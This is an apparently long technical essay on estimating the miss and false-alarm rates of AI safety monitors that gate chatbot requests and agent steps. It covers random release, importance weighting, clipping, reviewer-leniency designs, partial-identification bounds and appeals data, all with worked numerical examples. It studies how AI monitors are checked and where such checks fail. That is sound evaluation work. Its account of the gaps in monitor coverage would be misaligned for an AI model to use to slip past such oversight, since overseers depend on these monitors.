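Whether to favour more suspicious cases depends on how the labels are obtained. Insurers learn whether a claim was fraudulent by investigating it, and they usually investigate the most suspicious claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that this can lead them to learn the wrong pattern of fraud, and recommends choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to how suspicious they are. The chance of investigation therefore rises with the suspicion score, whereas Stripe's chance of releasing a payment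 falls with it, because investigating a fraudulent claim prevents a loss and releasing a fraudulent payment causes one.

### Responses that nobody should release

These safety limits apply to average reward, so a hundred small losses count the same as one very large loss if the totals match. This is reasonable for card payments, because Stripe can put a price on a fraudulent payment, set a monthly budget and stop when it is spent.

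Such a budget makes no sense for a monitor that blocks instructions for making a biological weapon. The developer cannot take back an answer after a user has read it, and the people it endangers never agreed to take part in an experiment. Under a 5% release rule, the developer would deliberately give users some of these answers to estimate an error rate, and no gain in precision would justify that. The same goes for sexual images of children, encouragement of a suicidal user, and an agent's flagged command that might destroy a hospital's records. Lowering the release probability to one in 10,000 doesn't solve the problem, because the developer would still be choosing to let some of these cases through.

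Random release is easier to defend if the worst likely outcome is small and reversible, and if any harm falls on the developer. Examples are a monitor that blocks off-topic questions to a shop's chatbot and one that stops an agent from sending small refunds the company can absorb. If a monitor covers both low-risk and dangerous content, the developer should exempt the dangerous categories from random release, and will need a reliable way to recognise them.

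For requests too dangerous to release, the gate can use the random draw to choose which ones go to a grader instead of to the user. The grader can judge the stored request or an undelivered response, but cannot supply consequence labels. pᵢ becomes the chance that the gate selects the request for grading, and the formulas above stay the same. Grading adds no harm to users, so the developer can grade 20% of the flagged requests, or all of them, limited only by the cost of careful labels.

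## When the old monitor never let comparable cases through

Few gates release flagged requests at random. Most release every request that scores below a fixed threshold and block the rest, so each request's release probability is either 1 or 0. Weighting then changes nothing, because every released request has a weight of 1 and none of them can represent the blocked ones. For the new monitor in the million-request example, the true miss rate is 28%, but the weighted formula gives 62.5%, the same as leaving the blocked requests out.

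A longer log of the same kind doesn't help. With ten million requests, the old monitor would release 16,000 harmful ones, and the new monitor would miss 10,000 of those. The estimate would still be 62.5%, with a narrower confidence interval around the wrong number. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that a weighted estimate leaves out exactly the outcomes of the actions that the old rule never took. In the original log, those are the outcomes of releasing the 3,400 harmful requests that the old monitor blocked. A chatbot with no monitor would let through all 5,000 harmful requests, but the same formula would estimate 1,600, the number that the old monitor released.

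The answer even depends on how the analyst codes the labels, because plain weighting counts every unseen outcome as zero, whether zero stands for harmless or harmful. Out of a million requests, adding up the harmful ones gives 1,600, but adding up the harmless ones gives 988,400, which leaves 11,600 harmful. When Sachdeva and colleagues subtracted 1 from every reward in an experiment, which should make no difference, the rules they learned by plain weighting became much worse.

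Such gaps are common wherever actions follow hard rules. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) gives the examples of clinical guidelines that exclude a treatment for some patients and advertising systems that show certain ads only when set criteria are met.

Even a gate that releases some flagged requests can do so too rarely, leaving a handful of cases to dominate the estimate. Requests with identical records may also differ in something that a human reviewer saw but the log omits. More data helps when releases are rare, but not when the log omits such differences or the gate never releases comparable requests.

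### Rare releases and large weights

Suppose the gate releases 0.1% of flagged requests at random. Each harmful request released this way adds 1,000 to the estimated number of harmful requests. The old monitor alone flags 400 harmful requests, and the gate will probably release none of them. The table assumes that the gate also releases three of the 3,000 harmful requests that both monitors flag, which is the expected number.

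| Harmful releases among requests only the old monitor flags | Chance | Estimated harmful requests in that group | New monitor's estimated miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 67% | 0 | 22% |
| 1 | 27% | 1,000 | 36% |
| 2 | 5% | 2,000 | 45% |

The estimate for the group is right on average, but no single log can produce the true number of 400.

The effective sample size usually gives a warning. With three harmful requests at a weight of 1,000 and 1,600 requests at a weight of 1, it is only about 7. But there is a 3% chance that the gate releases no harmful flagged requests, in which case all the weights are 1 and the effective sample size is the full 1,600. A fixed threshold always gives this result, because the measure can detect large weights in the log but not cases that are missing from it.

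Adding up the weights can expose wrong release probabilities, and it is also a better check for missing cases. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the average weight is expected to fall short of 1 by the share of the new rule's actions that the old rule never took. Suppose a developer believes the gate releases 5% of 10,000 flagged requests, but a forgotten blocklist always stops 2,000 of them. The weights of the released requests will add up to about 8,000 instead of 10,000.

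At a release rate of 0.1%, the standard error of the miss rate is roughly 13 percentage points. A log ten times as long would reduce it to about 4 points. The longer log would also contain about 34 harmful requests that the gate had deliberately let through, as many as the original log would contain at a 1% release rate.

Many analysts instead clip the weights, capping them at some maximum. The table shows how clipping affects the estimate at a 0.1% release rate, using the expected number of releases.

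| Largest weight allowed | Estimated miss rate | Approximate standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 (no clipping) | 28% | 13 points |
| 300 | 43% | 9 points |
| 100 | 54% | 5 points |
| 10 | 61% | 0.7 points |

A lower cap makes the estimate steadier but moves it towards 62.5%, the figure for unflagged requests alone. The standard error measures only chance variation, so it does not reflect the 33-point error in the steadiest estimate. Clipping is still reasonable when the capped cases are a small part of the total, but in a monitor's log they may contain most of the harm. Clipping does not help with a fixed threshold, because there are no large weights to cap.

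Trimming drops the rarely released cases altogether, so the estimate applies only to the cases that remain. Suppose a gate releases 5% of flagged requests that score up to 0.9, and one in 10,000 of those that score higher. An analyst who drops everything above 0.9 can get a sound estimate of the new monitor's miss rate on requests that the old monitor scored at 0.9 or less. The new monitor's overall miss rate is likely to be lower than this estimate, because the dropped requests include the most blatant harm, which it probably catches most often. The estimate is useful as long as the analyst reports the cut-off with it.

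### What the reviewer saw

Suppose 1,000 flagged requests all ask about lethal doses of common medicines, and the log records nothing else about them. Half come from hospital accounts and are harmless. Of the 500 from other accounts, 200 are harmful. A reviewer who can see the type of account releases 180 of the hospital requests and 20 of the others, including 8 harmful ones. The analyst sees 200 releases out of 1,000, counts each released request as five, and estimates that 40 of the 1,000 requests are harmful, when 200 are.

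Nothing about the weights looks wrong. They are all 5, they add up to 1,000, and the effective sample size equals the number of released requests. With a log ten times as long, the analyst would estimate 400 harmful requests instead of 2,000. But if the log recorded the account type, the analyst would find that the reviewer released only 4% of the requests from other accounts. Each of those would count as 25, and 8 × 25 gives the right answer. (If the reviewer had released none of them, the extra column would at least show the analyst where the gap was.)

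Training a model on these labels has the same problem. By De-Arteaga and colleagues' reasoning, the model would learn only how often requests are harmful among those a reviewer thought safe to release. Developers who want to use reviewers' decisions later should therefore log everything shown on the reviewer's screen.

### Forbidding, filling in or staying close

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to choose a new rule when the log has no examples of some actions because the old rule never took them. The developer can forbid those actions, estimate their outcomes, or consider only rules that seldom take them.

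For a monitor, forbidding those actions means the new system may never release a request that the old monitor would have blocked. The developer would run both monitors and block whatever either one flags. In the example, the developer can then work out from the log that the pair misses 1,000 harmful requests. But the pair keeps all 6,600 of the old monitor's false alarms and adds 2,400 more. The developer also has to keep the old monitor running, and after several replacements would be running every earlier monitor too. In the experiments, this approach performed poorly, probably because it ruled out many of the best actions.

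Filling in the missing outcomes doesn't restrict what the new monitor may do. The cautious version assumes that all 4,000 requests the new monitor would newly release are harmful. The new monitor then has 5,000 misses instead of 1,400, because every false alarm it corrects is again counted as a miss.

The alternative is to predict the missing labels with a model. If no requests of some kind went ahead, the doubly robust estimator does this automatically, since it has no labels to correct the model's prediction. Predictions are most believable just above the old threshold, where requests may closely resemble released ones that scored slightly lower, and least believable at the top of the scale. When Sachdeva and colleagues gave their prediction model fewer and fewer input features, every method that relied on it became substantially worse.

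Tamano tries to make predictions safer by using earlier contexts. A fixed gate's decision is certain once the current request is known, but it may be uncertain given only the user's previous message. For example, some users who ask about garden chemicals will next ask something the gate blocks, and others will not. Tamano calculates the weights from the earlier context and uses them to correct a prediction model. The result is right on average if the model's error depends only on the earlier context and the action. For a monitor, the model would have to be wrong by the same amount on blocked and released requests from users with the same previous message, which is hard to believe when most of the evidence of harm is in the current request.

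The remaining option is to consider only rules that stay close to the old one. Sachdeva and colleagues measure closeness by how often, on average, a new rule takes actions that the old one never took. The new monitor does so for 4,000 requests in a million, or 0.4%. Releasing them could add anywhere from zero to 4,000 misses to the known 1,000. A candidate that released only 200 requests the old monitor had blocked could add at most 200. This limit applies to the number of misses, but the miss rate also depends on the unknown amount of harm that both monitors block.

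Sachdeva and colleagues recommend choosing a new rule that stays close to the old one. This approach needs no prediction model, and it did well in their tests on an image collection and a set of credit-card transactions, as did the doubly robust method. However, the tests measured how good the chosen rule was, not how accurately anyone could predict its error rates. The approach suits a developer who is still choosing among many thresholds or candidates. For a developer with a single finished monitor, it only shows how much of the monitor's behaviour the log leaves untested.

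### Threshold changes and outages

Even a gate that blocks every request scoring above a threshold may have released some requests it would usually block, if the threshold changed. Suppose the threshold was 0.7 for three months of the year and 0.5 for the other nine. Requests that scored between 0.5 and 0.7 went ahead only during the three months. If traffic was the same all year, the analyst can treat their release probability as 25% and count each released request as four.

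If a developer raised the threshold because of many false alarms, the requests this let through will be unusually harmless, and the analyst will underestimate the harm in the rest. The change also gives no information about requests that scored above 0.7, because those never went ahead.

If the gate lets everything through when the monitor is down, an outage can expose even the highest-scoring requests. In a 30-day log with 10,000 flagged requests, a one-hour outage would release about 14 of them, and each would be weighted to represent 720 flagged requests. Because all 14 come from the same hour, a single persistent attacker could have sent most of them, so it is safer to treat the hour as one observation than as 14. If a surge in traffic caused the outage, the released requests represent traffic during the surge rather than the rest of the month.

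If each customer sets its own threshold, a request that one blocks may go through at another, which could also supply comparable cases. But customers choose thresholds to suit their users, so a hospital's released questions about poisons are a poor guide to those that a games company blocked.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

Human reviewers often disagree about similar cases, and a developer may assign cases to them more or less at random. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method that uses such disagreement. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned flagged requests, and 340 of each reviewer's requests are harmful.

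| Reviewer | Requests released | Harmful among released | Harmful among blocked (not in the log) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient | 600 | 90 | 250 |
| Strict | 200 | 16 | 324 |

The analyst takes the lenient reviewer's 600 releases, which all have labels, and ranks them by the new monitor's score. Blocking the 400 with the highest scores leaves 200, the same number as the strict reviewer released. If 8 of those 200 are harmful, the new monitor, used after the lenient reviewer, lets through half as many harmful requests as the strict reviewer. The analyst doesn't have to guess any missing labels, because the method only blocks requests that the lenient reviewer released.

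*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used this kind of comparison on bail decisions, with data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day. Stricter judges jailed a share of defendants 13.0 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and reduced failures to appear in court by 18.7%. Jailing the same number of defendants in order of the risk predicted by an algorithm would have reduced failures by 32.9%.

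That result covers only jailing more people. To estimate the effect of letting the algorithm make every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues also needed outcomes for people the judges had jailed but the algorithm would release. They estimated these from released defendants with similar records, so the estimates could again be wrong if judges had noticed something the records omit. Likewise, a monitor's log contains outcomes for actions a stricter monitor would newly block, but not for those a more lenient one would newly allow.

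Contraction therefore doesn't quite test the new monitor on its own, because the new monitor might release some of the 400 requests that the lenient reviewer blocked. Those 400 include 250 of the 340 harmful requests. The method also can't assess any release rate above the lenient reviewer's 60%, and its precision depends on how many cases that one reviewer handled. If the lenient reviewer is unusually good at spotting harm, some of the new monitor's measured performance will be due to the reviewer. Kleinberg and colleagues considered whether this explained their results and found evidence that it didn't.

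Requests must be assigned to reviewers nearly at random. A manager who sends the hardest requests to the most experienced reviewer would ruin the comparison. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to studies of this kind, says shift rotations can make assignment nearly random. It also says the choice of reviewer must affect outcomes only through the reviewer's decision. This condition fails if the lenient reviewer answers within a minute and the strict one takes a day, because some of the strict reviewer's users will give up before they can do any harm.

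Analysts often also use the reviewers to estimate harm in requests that neither of them released. The usual assumptions for this are demanding because they imply that all decision-makers are equally skilled, according to *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024), which follows an argument by the economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes a partial check on equal skill among recruiters choosing whom to interview. If lenient recruiters made better use of unrecorded information, a model trained on the applicants they chose should overestimate how well the strict recruiters' choices turn out.

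Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and work out what random assignment can establish about everyone. When two reviewers have equal caseloads, their formula becomes:

harmful share = (lenient reviewer's harmful releases − strict reviewer's harmful releases) ÷ (lenient reviewer's releases − strict reviewer's releases)

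The numbers above give 74 ÷ 400, or 18.5%, but the true share is 34%. The formula is right only if moving requests from the strict reviewer to the lenient one raises their average chance of release by the same amount for harmful and harmless requests. Here it raises the chance by 22 percentage points for harmful requests and 49 for harmless ones. Any competent pair of reviewers is likely to show some difference of this kind.

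Chen, Li and Mao think the assumption is too strong for many real cases. Without it, random assignment only narrows the harmful share to a range, in this example 9% to 49%. They tested both approaches on 10,459 loan applications with ten simulated loan officers. Classifiers trained on the ranges were more accurate than those trained on the formula, even when the formula's assumption held. They suggest this is because the ratio is hard to estimate.

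### Fifty decisions in a row

Overlap becomes much scarcer when the gate decides on each of an AI agent's many steps. To learn how a run would end under the new gate, the analyst needs logged runs in which the old gate's decision at every step matched the one the new gate would have made. If the two gates agree with probability 0.9 at each of 50 steps, independently, they agree on every step in only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of runs. That leaves about 52 usable runs out of 10,000.

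The weight for a run of T steps is a product of ratios:

w = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

Here r_t is the probability that the new gate would take the logged decision at step t, given everything that had happened by then, divided by the same probability for the old gate. The probabilities of the agent's own choices cancel out if the agent responds the same way to the same history under both gates. Suppose the old gate randomly departs from the new gate's decision one time in ten. Then r_t is 1 ÷ 0.9 when the gates agree and 0 when they disagree, so each of the 52 runs has a weight of 194 and the other 9,948 have zero weight.

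*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this problem across the sciences. It gives a general rule for steps that are independent and statistically identical. The average squared weight after T steps equals the average squared ratio for one step, raised to the power T. A mild mismatch at each step therefore becomes severe over a long run.

If the old gate always stops something that the new gate would allow, the product doesn't exist for runs that go past that point. If one run in a hundred reaches this gap, the other 99 can still occur under both gates. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that one such gap makes the two sets of runs mutually singular, meaning they have essentially no runs in common. Their proof shows only that the ratio doesn't exist.

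### A log that covers every state

A log in which few complete runs match may be inadequate, even if it often includes every state an agent can be in and every action there. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves that predictions from such a log can fail badly when the old rule's choices depend on what happened earlier. Zhang and Jiang had conjectured a result of this kind in 2025.

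Jajoo constructs two worlds, each with two lanes that look identical to the observer. At every step, an agent can continue in its lane or take one of two resets, each of which puts it in a known lane. The worlds differ only in which lane the agent enters if it continues at the first step. At the end, the agent has a 25% chance of a reward in one lane and a 75% chance in the other. The rule under evaluation always continues, so its average reward is 0.25 in one world and 0.75 in the other.

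The old rule chose its first action at random. After that, it continued with probability 2/3 at each step until it took a reset. Once it had taken one, it was most likely to repeat the latest reset. Any reset erases the effect of the first step, so only runs that always continued can help an analyst tell the two worlds apart. These make up ⅓ × (⅔)^(H−2) of runs with H steps, so the number of logged runs the analyst needs grows in proportion to (3/2)^H. This holds for every estimator, even with complete descriptions of both worlds and unlimited computing power.

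A simulation on a grid matched the theory. For each length, Jajoo calculated how many runs the best possible estimator needs to be right 90% of the time, then tested that number on 512 simulated logs.

| Steps | Runs that always continue | Logged runs needed | Failures in simulation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1 in 7 | 43 | 10.2% |
| 8 | 1 in 34 | 219 | 8.6% |
| 12 | 1 in 173 | 1,110 | 10.2% |
| 16 | 1 in 876 | 5,618 | 9.2% |
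| 20 | 1 in 4,434 | 28,441 | 10.0% |
| 24 | 1 in 22,445 | 143,982 | 9.6% |

At every length, the required log contains only about six informative runs.

The usual coverage checks miss the gap because they concern only the agent's current lane, while the answer depends on where the first step led. The old rule takes every action at least one time in six, whatever has happened before. At every step after the first, each lane holds at least a third of the runs. Later events in the log also distinguish the lanes by a margin that doesn't shrink as runs get longer. The gap becomes obvious if the analyst also tracks whether a run has ever taken a reset, because runs without one are extremely rare. The effective sample size of the whole-run weights would also show it, at about 6 out of 143,982.

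Jajoo built this example as a worst case, so other logs of long runs may still be useful. The proof shows that these coverage checks can't give a general guarantee, but better guarantees are possible if, for example, early events soon stop mattering. Some monitor logs do share the example's troublesome features. A blocked agent may take another route, and the rest of the run then doesn't show where the first route would have led. The gate's behaviour can also depend on history, as when Anthropic's coding agent hands over to a person after three denials in a row. In the simulations, fresh runs under the rule being evaluated removed the difficulty, and seven were enough at every length tested.

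## Upper and lower limits on error rates when labels stay missing

If the old monitor never released a certain kind of request, the log cannot determine the new monitor's exact error rates, but it can still rule out some values. A quantity is identified if unlimited data and the stated assumptions would leave only one possible value. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified if several values fit the data. The analyst then reports bounds, the lowest and highest of those values.

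The textbook notes that Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often so wide. The economist Charles Manski returned to the idea around 1990. In the approach described in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), the analyst starts with the range that the data alone allow, then adds assumptions and reports how much each one narrows it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) contrasts this with "incredible certitude", the habit of reporting exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. Stronger assumptions can narrow the range, but they make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*.

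### Right about every blocked request, or wrong about every one

Suppose the analyst has correct labels for the 990,000 requests that the old monitor released, and none for the 10,000 it blocked. Let a be the number of harmful requests among the 6,000 that both monitors block, and b the number among the 4,000 that only the old monitor blocks. For the new monitor:

miss rate = (1,000 + b) ÷ (1,600 + a + b)

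false-positive rate = (8,400 − a) ÷ (998,400 − a − b)

The log doesn't restrict a or b, so a can be anything from 0 to 6,000 and b anything from 0 to 4,000. The table shows the results at these extremes.

| Assumption about the blocked requests | a | b | New monitor's miss rate | New monitor's false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New monitor is right about all of them | 6,000 | 0 | 13% | 0.24% |
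| All are harmful | 6,000 | 4,000 | 43% | 0.24% |
| None are harmful | 0 | 0 | 62.5% | 0.84% |
| New monitor is wrong about all of them | 0 | 4,000 | 89% | 0.84% |
| True labels | 3,000 | 400 | 28% | 0.54% |

The miss rate is therefore between 13% and 89%, and the false-positive rate is between 0.24% and 0.84%. A log ten times as long would give the same two ranges.

The ranges differ so much because the log contains far more labelled harmless requests than labelled harmful ones. It has 988,400 labelled harmless requests, so adding up to 10,000 more from the blocked requests hardly changes the total, and the new monitor could wrongly flag at most 6,000 of them. But it has only 1,600 labelled harmful requests. The blocked requests could include six times as many, and the new monitor might catch most of those or miss most of them.

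The upper and lower limits on the false-positive rate are close in absolute terms, though the upper limit is still three and a half times the lower one. They are precise enough for a developer to tell whether the monitor will wrongly flag more than one harmless user in a hundred, but not to estimate the workload of a team that reviews false alarms.

### Which monitor makes fewer errors

The old monitor misses 1,600 harmful requests and the new one misses 1,000 + b, so the new monitor has fewer misses exactly when b is below 600. The old monitor has 10,000 − a − b false positives and the new one has 8,400 − a, so the new monitor has fewer false positives exactly when b is below 1,600. The 6,000 requests that both monitors block don't affect either comparison.

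| Harmful requests among the 4,000 that only the old monitor blocks | New monitor's misses | New monitor's false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 600 | Fewer than the old monitor's | Fewer |
| Between 600 and 1,600 | More | Fewer |
| More than 1,600 | More | More |

Of the 4,000 requests, 400 are actually harmful. If reviewers can judge harm from the text of a request, they can find out which monitor misses more by labeling a small random sample. Suppose they label 300 of the 4,000 and find 30 harmful. The 95% interval for the harmful share is then about 7% to 14%, which is below the 15% at which the two monitors would miss the same number of harmful requests.

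An analyst who works out a separate range for each monitor's miss rate and then subtracts will get too wide a range for the difference. The old monitor's miss rate lies between 14% and 100%, and subtracting the ranges puts the new monitor's anywhere from 87 percentage points lower to 75 points higher. Some of those combinations are impossible, because they count the 6,000 requests as harmful when calculating one rate and harmless when calculating the other. Using the same a and b for both monitors gives a range from 37.5 points lower to 61 points higher. The ratio of the two miss rates equals (1,000 + b) ÷ 1,600, which doesn't depend on a.

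Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* that, for both error rates, bounding the difference directly gives a narrower range than subtracting separate ranges. They used about 48,000 synthetic patient records, modelled on a real programme for high-risk patients, to test whether an algorithm alone would choose patients better than doctors who saw the algorithm's advice. On one measure, how often each was right to leave a patient out, the direct method showed that the algorithm alone did worse in every group except White patients under 65. Subtracting separate ranges gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over.

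Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, gives an exact condition. Li studied rules for choosing which software tool an AI agent should use, with logs in which some tools had never been tried. If two rules would choose the same untried tool, its unknown result affects both equally and cancels. The difference between the rules is identified if, and only if, they never differ in how often they take an untried action. Otherwise, the range for the difference has width:

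W = (u − l) × average over requests of Σ |π(k) − π₀(k)|

The sum covers the untried actions k. The two rules take action k with probabilities π(k) and π₀(k), and every outcome lies between l and u. For monitors, the untried action is releasing a request that the old monitor blocked, and the outcome is 1 if harm gets through and 0 if not. In a million requests, the monitors differ on 4,000 that the old one blocked, so W is 0.004, or 4,000 misses per million. This matches the direct calculation, where the limits are 600 fewer misses and 3,400 more, a range of 4,000.

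### Monitors that only add blocks

Suppose the developer lowers the old monitor's threshold, or adds a second monitor behind it, so that the new system blocks everything the old one did plus 3,000 more requests. As with the pair of monitors described earlier, all of the new system's misses are then among requests the old monitor released, which have labels. If the 3,000 are the same ones as before, the developer knows, without labelling any blocked requests, that misses fall by 600 and false positives rise by 2,400.

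The developer also knows that the miss rate falls by 37.5% of its old value. The new miss rate could still be anywhere from 9% to 62.5%, because nobody knows how much harm the old monitor was catching.

Raising the threshold makes error rates harder to predict than lowering it does. If the new monitor's only change is to release 4,000 requests that the old one blocked, each release either adds a miss or removes a false positive. These add up to 4,000, but the log doesn't show how many of each there are.

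Li tested a compromise for rules that differ in both directions. Where the two rules disagree, it follows the new rule if the logging system had some chance of trying both choices, and otherwise keeps the old rule's choice. Blocking a request has a known result even without a trial, because no harm gets through. For monitors, the compromise therefore blocks whatever either one flags, including every false alarm the developer hoped to correct. In five runs on public tool-choice data with artificial gaps in the log, neither rule's own performance could be identified from the log, but the difference between the compromise and the old rule could be identified in all five. Replacing every untried choice with "do nothing" did not make the difference from the old rule identifiable in any run, because it also changed choices on which the two rules had agreed.

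### Harm that rises with the score

A developer who wants to release some of the 4,000 requests needs an assumption about them. A mild one is that harm never becomes less common as a risk score rises, which Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) suggest for medical risk scores in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. For the monitors, the analyst might assume that, among requests the old monitor blocked, harm is at least as common in those the new monitor flags as in those it does not.

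This rules out the worst case, in which all 4,000 requests that only the old monitor blocks are harmful and none of the 6,000 that both block are. The range of possible miss rates shrinks from 13–89% to 13–62.5%, with the maximum occurring when no blocked request is harmful. The figure calculated from released requests alone, which was badly wrong as an estimate, is now a valid upper limit. However, b can still be anything from 0 to 4,000, so the assumption doesn't help to choose between the monitors.

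The analyst can check for the same pattern among released requests. There, 20% of the requests the new monitor flags are harmful, compared with 0.1% of those it doesn't flag. This difference makes the assumption more plausible for blocked requests but doesn't prove it.

### Harm that changes gradually

Khan and colleagues concentrate on a stronger assumption, that similar cases have similar chances of a given outcome. If μ(x) is the chance that request x is harmful and d(x, x′) is a measure of how different two requests are, then for some number L:

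|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

For every released request x′, the chance of harm in a blocked request x is therefore between μ(x′) − L × d(x, x′) and μ(x′) + L × d(x, x′). The analyst uses the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit across all released requests, and keeps both between 0 and 1. Khan and colleagues prove that comparing blocked requests with one another doesn't tighten these limits, so the analyst only has to compare each blocked request with the released ones.

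Suppose the old monitor blocks every request that scores above 0.70, and 8% of the requests just below that score are harmful. Suppose also that the 4,000 requests that only the old monitor blocks score 0.05 above the threshold on average. If L is 1, a rise of 0.05 in the score can raise the chance of harm by at most 5 percentage points, so at most 8% + 5% = 13% of the 4,000 are harmful. That is 520 requests, below the limit of 600, so the new monitor misses fewer harmful requests than the old one. The conclusion holds for any L below 1.4.

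Khan and colleagues recommend reasoning backwards from the decision in this way, instead of committing to a value of L. The analyst finds how gradual the change must be for the decision to be right, and then asks whether that is believable.

The data can show that a value of L is too small, but never that it is large enough. If the share of requests that are harmful rises from 2% at a score of 0.60 to 8% at 0.70, L must be at least 0.6. That share may rise faster above the threshold, and with a good monitor it should. If 80% of requests with the top score of 1 are harmful, the average slope above the threshold is 2.4, so an L of 1.4 would be too small. A modest sample may also fail to reveal that L is too small. In a test on yeast data, Khan and colleagues concluded that an L of 2 was probably too small, but the fitted model violated that limit in fewer than 1% of samples of 5,000 cases,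 compared with 89% of samples of 10,000.

Where the assumption is reasonable, it can narrow the ranges a great deal. Khan and colleagues tested it on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page. Yahoo had chosen articles at random, so the data included outcomes that a more selective rule would have left out. They hid those outcomes and tried to bound the click rate of other rules. With L set to 1, their ranges were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case ranges. A prediction model used on its own overestimated the click rate.

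Each of those users was described by five numbers. If a developer converted the full text of each request into hundreds of numbers and compared those, most blocked requests would probably be far from every released one, making the limits too loose to help. Comparing requests by the monitor's score avoids this problem, but two requests with the same score can be very different.

### Gates that release some flagged requests

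Worst-case assumptions are needed only for requests whose labels are rarely or never observed. The gate in the earlier example releases 5% of flagged requests scoring up to 0.9, and one in 10,000 of those scoring higher. Trimming would drop the higher-scoring requests. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) instead keeps the whole population. It estimates outcomes in the usual way where the chance of observing them is above a cut-off, and assumes the best and worst possible outcomes for the rest.

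Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged requests score above 0.9, and the new monitor flags all of them too. For the other 8,000, the random releases lead to estimates of 1,500 harmful requests that both monitors flag and 400 that only the old one flags. Let h be the unknown number of harmful requests among the 2,000. The new monitor's miss rate is then:

1,400 ÷ (3,500 + h)

It lies between 25% and 40%, compared with 13% to 89% when the gate released nothing. The false-positive rate lies between 0.49% and 0.69%. The new monitor has 200 fewer misses than the old one whatever h is, because the 2,000 requests cancel out in the comparison.

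Raising the cut-off treats more requests as unlabelled and widens the range, while lowering it includes rare releases with very large weights. Trying several cut-offs and reporting the narrowest interval usually overstates the precision, so Susmann and colleagues provide a correction that accounts for the search. In simulations with very uneven chances of treatment, their intervals were shorter than conventional ones and contained the true effect more often.

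Their method assumes that the log records everything that affected both release and harm. This assumption may fail when people decide what to release. For the hospital comparison, Guerdan and colleagues assumed instead that unrecorded information changes the odds of a decision by at most a factor Λ. Harm is then at most Λ times as common among blocked requests as among released ones with the same record.

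In the earlier example, a reviewer released 200 of 1,000 questions about lethal doses after seeing an account type that the log omitted, and 8 of the 200 (4%) were harmful. If Λ is 6, at most 24% of the 800 blocked questions are harmful, so at most 200 of the 1,000 are harmful. This limit equals the true number because the reviewer's odds of releasing a question from a non-hospital account were a sixth of the average odds. If the analyst had chosen a Λ of 3, the upper limit would have been 104, and the analyst could not have detected the mistake from the log. This method doesn't work with a fixed threshold, because the blocked questions had zero odds of release and multiplying those odds by any factor doesn't change them.

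### Appeals and user reports

Appeals supply a few of the labels that go missing when the monitor blocks people. Those who appeal are not typical of everyone blocked, so an analyst can't estimate an error rate from their appeals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that appeals still give a lower bound on the number of wrongful blocks. Each successful appeal is one wrongful block, however unusual the person who appealed, so there are at least as many wrongful blocks as successful appeals.

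Let D be the number of blocks, R the number reversed on appeal, and C the number of released items that the developer later judged harmful after a user's report. Let ε be the share of reversals that were mistaken, and δ the share of confirmed reports that were. Then:

false positives ≥ (1 − ε) × R

misses ≥ (1 − δ) × C

recall ≤ T ÷ (T + (1 − δ) × C)

Recall is one minus the miss rate. T is an upper limit on the number of correct blocks, and the simplest such limit is D − (1 − ε) × R.

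Suppose users win 3,000 appeals against the old monitor's 10,000 blocks, and reports reveal 500 harmful requests that it released. If the appeals and reports were all decided correctly, T is 7,000 and recall is at most 7,000 ÷ 7,500, or 93.3%, so the old monitor's miss rate is at least 6.7%. That lower limit is far below the true 32%, but it would be enough to show that a developer had broken a promise to catch 95% of harm.

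Replacing T with an audit's best estimate of the number of correct blocks is a natural mistake, but it can put the ceiling on recall below the true recall. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, all 100 blocks are correct and there are 5 confirmed misses, so true recall is 100 ÷ 105, or 95.2%. If the audit wrongly estimates that 95 blocks were correct, the calculated ceiling is 95 ÷ 100, or 95%.

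### Using appeals to judge the new monitor

The paper is about the system already in use, but replay extends its method to a replacement. If 2,500 of the 3,000 successful appeals concern the 4,000 requests that only the old monitor blocks, then at least 2,500 of those requests are harmless. The number of harmful ones, b, is therefore at most 1,500. Because b is below 1,600, the new monitor certainly has fewer false positives. It could still miss anywhere from 600 fewer to 900 more harmful requests than the old monitor.

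Showing that the new monitor also has fewer misses would take more than 3,400 successful appeals from this group. Only 3,600 of the group's requests are harmless, so nearly everyone wrongly blocked would have to appeal and win. Appeals are therefore much more useful for showing that a new monitor would reduce false alarms than for showing that it is safe.

The conclusion about false positives also depends on careful reviewing, because it fails if 4% or more of the 2,500 successful appeals were granted by mistake. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even value so that readers can judge it. In their example, with 47,000 reversals among a million removals and a promise that at most 3% of removals are wrongful, the break-even value is much higher, at 36%.

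A developer can check most of what the method assumes:

| Assumption | How to check it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each counted reversal belongs to a different block from the period studied | Trace every reversal to its original block | The count of false positives may be too high |
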